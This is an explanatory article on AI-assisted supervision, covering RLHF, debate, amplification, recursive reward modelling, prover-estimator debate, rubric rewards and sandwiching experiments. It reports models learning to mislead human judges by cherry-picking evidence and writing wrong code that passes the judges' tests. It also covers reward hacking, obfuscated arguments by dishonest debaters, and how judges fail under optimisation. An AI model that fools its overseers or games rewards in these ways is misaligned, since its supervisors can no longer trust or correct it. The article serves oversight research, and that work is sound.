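# Training signals and research outputs: what must be checked when AI helps supervise AI, and when

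## Two things AI help can produce: a training signal or a piece of research

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Much of this work is supervision, in which someone looks at what a model did, decides how good it was, and changes the model accordingly. Models now do work that people find hard to judge, so researchers use other AI systems to help judge it. AI-assisted supervision means any use of AI systems to help people judge or train other AI systems, or make them safe.

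AI help can produce a training signal or a research output. A training signal consists of the rewards, labels or preferences that a training program uses to update a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A research output is a technique, experimental result, proof or argument that people read, test and act on. Anyone checking the product needs to know early which kind it is, because mistakes spread differently when software processes hundreds of thousands of training signals than when people read a few pieces of research at a time.

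### How judgements train a model

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large model that had to continue a sentence about the US president in 2006. It supplied the name George W. Bush and then rambled on through scraps of unrelated web text. To turn such a model into an assistant, developers first show it questions with good answers, roughly ten thousand of them in the recipe that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published with its InstructGPT model in 2022. After that they train it on judgements:

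1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt. Researchers call the model at this stage the policy, meaning something that chooses answers or actions.
2. A judge, who may be a person, a model or a combination of both, picks the better answer.
3. Developers collect many such verdicts and train a reward model to predict them. For any answer, the reward model puts out a single number.
4. The policy writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This step repeats until performance levels off.

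The reward model gives answer y to prompt x a score, r(x, y). Training it means minimising −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) across all the comparisons, where y₁ is the answer the judge preferred, y₂ is the answer the judge rejected, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The expression shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. Training the policy then means maximising the average of r(x, y) − β·KL, where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Developers include the penalty because r only approximates what they want, and a policy that strays far from its starting point can find answers on which r is badly wrong.

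People supply only some of the verdicts. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, estimated that InstructGPT needed about 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 training episodes, where an episode is one prompt, one answer and one reward. He thought this was few enough episodes for people to score them all by hand. Training recipes have since grown, and Tülu 3, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million preference pairs. According to Lambert, one human comparison costs a dollar or more in 2026, while a verdict from a strong AI model costs less than a cent.

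All this works as long as the judge can tell good answers from bad. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) separate three quantities that are easy to confuse: what the developers want, such as a correct answer; what a human judge approves; and what the reward model scores. Training optimises only the score. If it goes on long enough, the score keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called over-optimisation. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy really has become better at earning the score, but the score doesn't fully match what the developers want.

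If only the reward model is wrong, somebody can notice. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an Atari experiment in which an agent trained against a frozen reward model earned more and more reward from it while its score in the actual game plummeted. The game score revealed the problem. A human judge who cannot tell correct output from incorrect output is a worse problem, because then the check itself has failed.

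Wen and colleagues measured what happens in that case. They trained small models (seven billion parameters) by the standard method, some to answer questions about long passages and argue for their answers, others to write programs. Then 45 people judged the results, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. After training, the judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, depending on the set-up, but the share that were correct hardly changed. On programs, the judges' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The question-answering models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model wrote incorrect code that passed the judges' own tests.

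The models were small and the judges were rushed, so we can't assume those percentages hold for a current system. But the mechanism doesn't depend on either condition. More time helps only when a person could judge the work if they had enough of it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks "beyond human scale" where more time isn't enough, such as setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can take in enough to judge an AI system's decisions on these tasks, and real-world results arrive too slowly to train on.

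### One question, two products

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model is honest, and gives the question to a second AI system.

In one version, the second system reads 100,000 of the model's answers and scores each for honesty. A training algorithm uses every score, adjusting the model's parameters a little each time. People might look through a few hundred. At Lambert's prices, the batch costs under $1,000, compared with $100,000 or more for human verdicts, which is a large part of the appeal. A single wrong score has almost no effect because the other 99,999 outweigh it. But if the scorer mistakes hedging for honesty, it will make that mistake thousands of times in the same direction, and the model will learn to hedge. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human verdicts have high noise and low bias, while AI verdicts have low noise and high bias, so collecting more of them tends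 not to correct an AI scorer's mistakes.

In the other version, the second system designs a new test for honesty, tries it on several models and writes a report. The report's users are people, namely researchers who might adopt the test and managers who have to decide whether the model is fit for release. Perhaps a dozen people will read it carefully, and they may spend weeks on it. If the test misses lies that a model tells only when it has reason to think nobody can check, every model that lies this way will pass for as long as people rely on the test. Because there is only one report, there are no others to offset the error.

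Unlike a training algorithm, readers of a research report can doubt it. They can rerun the test on a model they have deliberately made dishonest, ask for the data, or set the report aside. Scores used in training change the model's parameters, and the sure way to undo that change is to go back to an earlier copy of the model and train again.

### Where the two aims came from

AI help was first proposed as a way to produce a training signal. Three papers, published within seven months of each other in 2018, described ways to get one for tasks that people cannot judge unaided. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue before a human judge and rewarding the winner. Christiano and colleagues introduced iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer them, and the model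 learns from the combined result. Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which each trained agent helps people judge the next. All three methods belong to scalable oversight, the family of methods that use AI to help people judge work they could not judge well alone.

Each of these schemes uses the verdicts only to train the model. Irving and colleagues expected human time to be too expensive for people to judge every debate, so a trained reward predictor would judge most of them. After training, the system can answer without a debate.

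Research appeared in the 2018 proposals as a training task. Leike and colleagues imagine training an agent to run experiments and write a paper. A helper agent checks whether the experiments were sound and whether the paper is clear, novel and faithful to its results, and a person uses those checks to grade the work. The important output is the grade, which trains the agent. Leike and colleagues do not discuss whether anyone later acts on the paper's findings.

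The newer aim, using AI to produce research, came up in 2022. On 29 March, Leike published two posts in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. One argued for the older aim, AI-assisted human feedback. The other, *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), borrowed a business term for the first version of a product that is just good enough to be useful. Leike meant an AI system aligned just well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. (The 2018 paper on reward modelling had used the same phrase for a method good enough to align agents in practice.) The work such a system would do is now called automated alignment research, in which AI agents propose ideas, run experiments and write up conclusions.

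Leike reasoned that people might not be able to find a complete solution to alignment on their own. He also saw more promising projects than people to pursue them, and thought automation would let an organisation turn computing power into alignment progress. AI systems work fast and in parallel, so people could pick the best of 100 machine-made ideas, or of a million. This assumes that judging an idea is easier than having it, which other researchers dispute.

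OpenAI made the plan official in July 2023. Its new Superalignment team, under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, set out to build a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem within four years, according to the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sets out a more demanding version of the goal. Leike had asked only for a system that accelerates the work, while Carlsmith asks for AI labour that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Carlsmith adds that people may still be reading and checking the research at that point, so reaching it does not mean "hand-off", his word for the moment when people stop playing any meaningful part in ensuring the research's quality or safety.

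The new aim demanded less of the AI system than the plans of 2018 did, though it raised another demand. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* lists an internet connection, persistent memory and long-term goals as things an automated researcher can do without. The researcher also doesn't have to report every flaw it knows of in a proposal, provided people have some other way to find them. Scalable oversight has less to achieve too, because recursive reward modelling only has to work well enough to supervise a lot of alignment research, rather than for systems of any ability.

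The same post calls for "more intense scrutiny on the research product", because the research will presumably shape how people build the next generation of AI systems, and a system that wanted power over humans could try to gain it that way. A bad reward damages the model being trained, but a bad research result that people believe can also damage models that have not been built yet. The post of March 2022 also raises a worry about the whole project, that a system good at alignment research may closely resemble one that speeds up general AI progress more than it speeds up alignment. Leike's answer was that machine learning research would probably become automated anyway, in which case the project would not change the overall pace. The case for the project depends fairly heavily on this forecast of what other people will do.

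### The same verdict can be either

Training signals and research outputs differ in how they are used, and one method can serve both. Irving and colleagues designed debate for training, but one of their thought experiments concerns a single document, a proof thousands of pages long in mathematics that the judge has never seen. One AI system claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Its opponent replies that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem. They narrow the disagreement to one inference simple enough for the judge to check. The judge's verdict could go to a training algorithm as one reward among a great many. The same verdict could also help a mathematician judge this one research output and decide whether to build on the proof, and then a lot may depend on the verdict being right.

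A judgment about a piece of research can also become a training signal. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) treated the question "Is this good alignment research?" as a yes-or-no task without an answer key. He wanted a supervision signal for it so that he could train a model on the answers. A reviewer's opinion of a paper, which ordinarily decides whether anyone acts on the paper, then becomes a reward for the system that wrote it, and the same opinion can easily serve both purposes within a week.

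The honesty test is likewise a research output while people read the report and argue over it. If they accept the test and use it to score the next 100,000 answers in training, it supplies a training signal. If the test misses some kind of lie and the readers didn't notice, that kind of lie will go unpunished throughout the run.

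## How debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling produce a reward

In debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling, very little of the AI help reaches the model being trained. Debate reduces a long exchange of arguments to a win for one side, amplification reduces a tree of questions and answers to one question and one answer, and recursive reward modelling reduces many helpers' reports to a person's opinion of one piece of work.

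### Debate

Irving and colleagues set out the game as follows:

1. Two models see the same question.
2. Each gives an answer. The answers may agree.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A judge reads the debate and picks the model that said the most useful true thing.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, for example +1 and −1, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the models accordingly.

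Only those two numbers are used as rewards in training. Both debaters can be copies of one model, so neither is much stronger than the other.

One example in the paper is choosing where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge prefers Bali because of the weather. The Alaska debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the Bali debater replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge had thought of neither point. The debate follows a single line of argument rather than covering everything that bears on the choice, and a debater that switches to Hawaii halfway through loses.

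This rewards honesty only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. Their theoretical support for it comes from computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Let H be a check that the judge can finish in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. Alone, the judge can settle questions in the class P. If a model may propose a solution x, the judge can settle those in NP, which have the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) holds". With two debaters, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) holds", so a statement wins only if no reply can refute it. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of statements can also grow polynomially, the judge can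 settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

For example, suppose the question is how many primes there are below a trillion. One debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which also determines the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent names a half where it is. The debater then splits that half in the same way. After about forty halvings, one number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

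The opponent has the difficult job, because it must know the right counts to name the wrong half. The theorem assumes that it does, since both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. It also assumes that the judge never gets the final check wrong. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE.

The theorem also doesn't cover training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that don't know how the judge decides and have to learn it from the verdicts. It constructs cases where opposed debaters never learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Wrong verdicts can also cause disproportionately many mistakes. In some of the paper's cases, a learner makes d mistakes in total if the judge is faultless,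 but a number proportional to d times k if the judge gives k wrong verdicts. In ordinary online learning, k wrong labels add only slightly more than k mistakes. These are worst cases, so they don't show how a typical debate would go, but they rule out a general guarantee that a few wrong verdicts will have little effect.

For the debate reward to be right, all of the following must hold:

- For any false answer, the opponent can find a flaw and lead the judge to it with the computing power it has.
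- The judge settles the last small disagreement correctly, even when the truth goes against the judge's own beliefs.
- Any evidence a debater reveals, such as a passage from a document, is genuine.
- Training gets close to perfect play and stays there. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both models become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to a model that starts lying again.
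- Play that is only close to perfect is still honest.
- The reward predictor, which replaces the judge in most debates, gives the verdicts that the judge would have given.

### Amplification

Amplification has no opponents. A person combines the answers that copies of the model give to parts of a question, and the model learns to give the combined answer by itself. The version that Christiano and colleagues built also has a second model that imitates the person, because a person couldn't work through enough questions. Its parts run in parallel, but written as a loop it looks like this:

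```
X  = the model being trained
H  = the person
H' = a model that imitates H

repeat:
    # the person works through a few questions
    draw a question Q
    H asks subquestions one at a time; X answers each
    H combines the subanswers into an answer A
    train H' to predict H's subquestions and final answer

    # the imitator works through many more
    draw a question Q
    H' asks subquestions one at a time; X answers each
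    H' combines the subanswers into an answer A
    store the pair (Q, A)

    train X to produce A when it sees only Q
```

X is trained only on the pairs (Q, A). It learns to copy the answers, so this version involves no reward, though Christiano and colleagues mention that the combined answers could instead define a reward for reinforcement learning.

One of their test tasks is simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose each number from 1 to 8 points to another: 1→4, 4→6, 6→2, 2→7, 7→3, 3→8, 8→5 and 5→1. The task is to find where you end up if you start at 1 and follow four arrows. H can look up one arrow at a time.

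In the first round, H splits the question into two two-step questions, but X answers them at random, so H's final answer is worthless. H can answer two-step questions without X, though, by looking up two arrows. Two steps from 1 lead to 6, so the pair "two steps from 1: 6" goes into the training data along with many like it, and X learns to answer two-step questions directly. The program drops each pair after about ten uses, so the worthless early answers don't stay in the data.

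In the second round, H splits the four-step question the same way. X now answers that two steps from 1 lead to 6, and that two steps from 6 lead to 7. H gives 7 as the answer. X is then trained on the four-step question paired with that answer, and learns to answer four-step questions directly. The next round uses eight-step questions. Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher, described this process on AXRP (2021) as imitating a deeper and deeper tree of delegated tasks.

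If X had answered 3 instead of 7 to the question about 6, the pair "four steps from 1: 3" would have gone into training as if it were right, because the loop contains no answer key. Christiano and colleagues saw errors carry upward in their experiments. Combined answers at each level were slightly less accurate than X's answers at the level below, since each combined answer needed several of X's answers to be right.

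On five tasks of this kind, X learned nearly as fast as a model trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for ordinary training. A hand-written program played the part of H, though, so the experiments show that the loop can be stable but not that people can split up real problems. Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a transit system. A person could ask copies of the model about cost, capacity and risk, but would still have to decide how much each matters. The model is supposed to learn those value judgements from the combined answers.

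Amplification therefore depends on these claims:

- At every stage, a person working with several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. The improvement can be small.
- Right answers to the parts are enough to settle the whole, and the person combines them correctly, value judgements included.
- The training questions cover the subquestions as well as the questions people care about.
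- The imitator H' keeps behaving as the person would, even as X's answers change.
- Errors shrink or at least stay bounded from round to round.

### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues keep the ordinary reward model and give the person helpers. Calling the agents A[1], A[2] and so on, and their reward models r[1], r[2] and so on, the recursion is:

```
the user judges A[1]'s work unaided
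train r[1] on those judgements
train A[1] to score well on r[1]

for k = 2, 3, 4, ...
    A[k-1] helps the user judge A[k]'s work
    train r[k] on the user's judgements
    train A[k] to score well on r[k]
```

The helper's reports affect training only through the user's judgements. The user keeps giving feedback while the agent trains, to stop it from exploiting a frozen reward model, as the agent in the Atari experiment did.

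Suppose the top-level agent is learning to write fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the user too long, so helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the prose. The user then grades the novel from their reports. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, so the user can train the helpers with plain reward modelling.

If an agent is writing a novel and nobody checks whether it is original, nothing in the reward stops the agent from copying. Leike and colleagues argue more generally that the breakdown of an evaluation must cover every aspect of the task, since the agent may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. They suggest having one agent propose the breakdown and another look for what it omits.

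The reward for A[k] is right if:

- People's intentions can be learned from their feedback accurately enough.
- Judging the work is easier than doing it, and each helper's job is narrower than the job it helps to judge. Leike and colleagues concede that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer may be as hard as finding it. They would ask for an explanation as well, since an explanation is usually easier to judge than to produce.
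- The helpers' reports cover every aspect that matters.
- Mistakes by A[k−1] don't cause larger mistakes in A[k]. Leike and colleagues leave this open, and their comparison of the scheme to a proof by induction depends on it.
- The reward model stays accurate on new kinds of behaviour that the agent discovers, and the agent really learns what the reward model rewards.

### Flaws that nobody can find

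The debater that had to name the wrong half of the primes faced a problem that also arose in real debates. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe people debating physics questions in front of human judges. A debater defending a wrong answer could often build an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument that both sides know is flawed, though neither can find the flaw.

The clearest example comes from cryptography. A dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains none. At least one of those ten claims is false, but the opponent would have to factor the number to say which, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. If the opponent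 picks a range at random, it will probably challenge a true claim, and the debater can divide each range again and make the same claims about the smaller ranges.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the honest side could explain that factoring is hard. They found no similar way to expose the dishonest side in the physics debates. An honest argument can also have many steps that all have to be right, and a dishonest opponent can insist that there is a mistake somewhere. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a long argument, a vague claim that it contains a mistake, and a step that looks fine when checked.

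They concluded that debate can be trusted only when random checking would find a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it fails only if many steps are wrong. They expect the same limit to apply to amplification. Writing out every step in a form that people can check would avoid the problem, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the result may be far too long to produce, even when the model's own reasoning is short.

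### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) makes the opponent's job easier. The opponent, called the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and no longer has to find the mistake. The model making the argument is called the prover.

1. The prover answers a question yes or no. The estimator gives a probability that the right answer is yes. The prover gets a small starting reward if a random draw from that probability matches its answer.
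2. The prover calls the estimator's probability too low (+1), about right (0) or too high (−1), and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The program draws one combination at random using those probabilities and applies an agreed rule, which returns 1 if the combination makes the main claim true and 0 otherwise. The prover earns the stake × its call × (the result − the estimator's earlier probability), and the estimator loses the same amount.
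5. The prover picks a subclaim to continue with, and the stake goes up. In the last round a human judgement replaces the random draw.

Suppose the estimator gave the main claim a probability of 0.9, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply only 0.6. A prover that called 0.9 too high is rewarded for exposing this inconsistency, and receives −1 × (0.6 − 0.9) = 0.3 of the stake on average.

In the factoring example, the estimator can answer that exactly one of the ten claims is false, with each equally likely. This is consistent with its original estimate that the number isn't prime, so the prover can't expose a contradiction. Whichever claim the prover pursues is probably true, and the estimator's probability for it is off by only 0.1. If the prover repeats the trick, the next probability is off by about 0.01. The dishonest prover gets very little reward, and the estimator doesn't have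 to factor anything.

A dishonest estimator can use the same tactic against an honest prover. If a conclusion needs all ten of its steps, the estimator can make it seem false by giving each step a one-in-ten chance of being the false one, and the prover can't point to a large error in any single estimate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion flips with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim flips with probability at most ε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4. For the ten-step argument, ρ is 10.

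With d levels of splitting, an honest prover with a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) per debate on average. Against a prover that answers only a share p of questions correctly, some estimator can hold the average to p/ρ^(d+1) plus a small error. Truth therefore pays better, under these assumptions:

- The prover can correctly answer every subclaim in its argument, down to the last.
- It can find at least one stable way to split the question.
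- The human judgement in the last round is correct.
- The estimator can afford somewhat more computation than the prover. The bound contains a factor of 2^(3q), about a billion for ten subclaims, so q has to stay small.
- Training reaches an equilibrium in which the prover settles on a strategy and the estimator adapts to it.

If either of the first two assumptions fails, the method may reject a right answer but doesn't reward a wrong one on average, which is sensible for a safety method. Ordinary mathematical proofs tend to be unstable because one bad step can ruin them, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof-checking program for those parts. With ρ at 4 and five levels of splitting, their equilibrium theorem guarantees more than 95% correct answers only if each of the first two assumptions fails on no more than about one question in 400,000. A faulty definition of stability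 caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed the error, and the revision is dated July 2026.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, offer a simpler game for the same class of problems. The opponent can win at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive to single mistakes, or can pick a subclaim at random, using calculated odds, and continue the debate on that subclaim. Suppose a debater claims that 66 of 99 published papers support a conclusion, and that a majority is enough. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it, so a random pick finds a false claim at least a quarter of the time. If the debater claims only 50 supporting papers, a single wrong one would change the result, so the opponent can object.

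In this version, honesty is the best strategy on each individual question, whereas the earlier guarantee held only on average. The chance of catching a lie in one run is at least 1/ρ^d, which is 1 in 1,024 when ρ is 4 and there are five levels. By comparison, checking every claim at the bottom of a tree that splits into 99 parts five times would take 9.5 billion checks. Li and colleagues also prove that any method that can only ask for human judgements, and can't look into how people make them, needs about ρ^d of them. Methods of this kind therefore still can't handle a question that the debaters can split only in sensitive ways.

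### What developers train on now

Published training recipes produce AI-made rewards by simpler methods than debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which tests debate as a way to produce rewards, current training often uses reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback.

In a common kind of AI feedback, a model grades answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward as the sum of each criterion's score times its weight. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), one model writes a rubric for each prompt, and a judge model grades the answer on one criterion at a time as yes, part or no. Suppose yes counts as 1, part as a half and no as 0, and the weights are 3, 2 and 1.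 An answer graded yes, part and no then earns 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 out of 6, and training uses this number as the reward.

The grader may itself be trained on AI feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models grade each answer, and a smaller model learns to reproduce their median score on each criterion. People can supply reasons as well as verdicts. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses written human critiques to train a reward model that writes its own critiques.

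A rubric splits an evaluation into parts, much as recursive reward modelling does, and has the same weakness. *RARE* (2026) notes that optimising an incomplete set of criteria can lead to reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what the developers wanted. Fixed criteria can also stop separating good answers from bad as the model changes, so *RARE* replaces criteria that no longer do so.

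Proof verifiers come closer to the 2018 designs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier to reward a model for writing mathematical proofs. Mathematicians first gave each sample proof a grade s, which was 1 if the proof was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors and 0 if it was fatally flawed. The verifier then read the proof, listed its problems and gave its own grade s′, for which it received a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|.

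This left a loophole, because the verifier could give a flawed proof the right grade while describing a flaw it didn't have. So mathematicians graded some of the verifier's reports too, and Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to predict those grades. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The reports' average quality score rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but that score also came from the meta-verifier.

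The proof-writing model writes a proof and assesses it. Its reward is 0.76 × the proof's grade + 0.24 × the score for the assessment. A worthless proof can therefore earn the model up to 0.24 if it accurately rates the proof as worthless, but nothing if it rates the proof as perfect.

As proofs got harder to grade, Shao and colleagues automated the grading. They ran the verifier many times on each proof and had the meta-verifier check every reported problem. A proof got the lowest grade that enough confirmed reports supported, or a 1 if no reported problem held up. They sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that spot checks agreed well with expert judgement. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) is stricter and accepts a proof only if all eight runs of its verifier accept it.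 This helps when only some runs catch a flaw, but not when every run misses it.

Li and colleagues call DeepSeek's method "debate-like" because one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. But the critic is rewarded for agreeing with an expert's grade, or later with a grade that AI systems worked out, rather than for beating the proof writer. The method also resembles recursive reward modelling because a model with the narrower job of checking proofs helps to train one with the broader job of writing them. But Leike and colleagues kept a person giving feedback at every level, whereas DeepSeek's final rounds had no human graders.

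A rubric reward is right only if the rubric covers what matters, the weights reflect how much each criterion matters, and the grader applies each criterion correctly to the model's current answers. A proof verifier's reward depends on the experts' grades being right, and on the verifier doing as well on new and harder proofs as on the ones they graded. Once the grading is automatic, it also depends on at least one run of the verifier catching each kind of error.

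## Checking an AI-assisted judge before and during training

Before training on a judge's verdicts, a developer can test the judge on questions with known answers. The tasks that call for scalable oversight have no answer key, so researchers imitate them by giving a task to people who lack relevant knowledge that others have.

### Non-experts with AI help, marked by experts

Ajeya Cotra proposed this design, called sandwiching, in 2021. The name refers to choosing a task on which the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, worked out the procedure and ran a first experiment. They illustrate it with medical advice, since a language model has absorbed more medical research than any clinician, along with a lot of debunked research and bad advice:

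1. People without medical training try to get only sound advice from the model, by prompting it or training it. They may not ask clinicians or read the medical literature.
2. They stop when they are convinced that they have succeeded.
3. Clinicians mark the result.
4. The researchers change the method and start again.

The aim is a method that works on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to do step 3 on tasks that are beyond any expert.

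The experiment was simpler and used answer keys in place of experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions, either from specialised exams or about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes for each story. They could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes.

| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
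| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the assistant's help, people closed 55% of the gap to expert level on the exam questions and 63% on the stories. Unlike a real supervisor, they saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the assistant. They were overconfident. When Bowman and colleagues pooled the participants' answers, the ones given with the highest confidence were right only 81% of the time on the exams and 88% on the stories. If these answers had served as rewards, up to a fifth of the most confident ones would have been wrong.

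### Does a debate help the judge?

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) took questions from the same collection of stories but hid the stories from the judges. Two AI debaters could read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. A program marked which of their quotations were genuine. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, where a single AI argues for an answer that is wrong half of the time and the judge can ask it questions. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%.

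Some of that gain may have come from the debaters quoting text that the judge couldn't otherwise see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks. On six of them, including mathematics and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy, but it had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone, and on the text-only tasks a judge as strong as the debaters did worse after a debate.

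Kenton and colleagues also studied cases where the AI system argued for the answer it would itself have chosen, which is closer to what happens in training. A lone consultant convinced the judge about equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. In a debate, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers but accepted slightly fewer of the right ones.

For a training signal, it is usually worth rejecting some right answers in order to reward fewer wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model being trained that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. The study paired five stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. One copy of the stronger model proposed an answer, and a second copy, the critic, was free to agree or disagree. In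 three of the pairs, adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only the proposer. In the other two, it made no difference.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. A developer can measure both properties before training. However, five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the three successful ones also had the most capable models. A single critique helped about as much as a longer exchange.

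The judge matters as much as the method. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though this could be due to chance. According to the study, evaluations need to account for what judges believed before the debate, since a judge who already knew the answer would make any method look good. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which the two models work through their disagreement together. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with the cooperative format, but two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

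Developers therefore have to test their own judge, with their own debaters, on the kind of question they will train on, rather than rely on figures from someone else's experiment. They also need to check the answer key. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that machine-made answer labels were often wrong, and its researchers abandoned three public test sets because of poor answers. Other sets were so easy that the models gave too few wrong answers to show whether a judge could catch them.

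### Why a good score before training isn't enough

A test with known answers mostly measures how the judge handles ordinary responses. Training pushes the policy toward responses that the judge scores highly, and these can be very unusual.

Suppose 1% of a policy's answers are wrong but contain something that makes the judge score them above every honest answer. The judge ranks all the other answers perfectly. If a developer tests the judge on random pairs of answers, it will pick the better one about 98% of the time, because only about 2% of pairs contain one of these wrong answers and one honest answer. But if the developer draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score (best-of-n sampling), the result is wrong whenever any of them is wrong, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

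| Answers drawn | Chance that the chosen answer is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.99% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row. The only difference is how hard the developer searches for a high score.

Reinforcement learning does something similar. Maximising the average of r − β·KL multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If wrong answers score 1 and honest answers score 0, a β of 0.5 raises the share of wrong answers from 1% to 7%, and a β of 0.1 raises it to 99.6%. A larger β would keep the share down but would also hold back real improvements. AI agents doing research can exploit a test score in the same way.

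Best-of-n sampling is also a low-compute way to test how training might affect a judge's accuracy. When Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive of a consultant's arguments, the judge became less accurate, but it became more accurate when they did the same for both sides of a debate.

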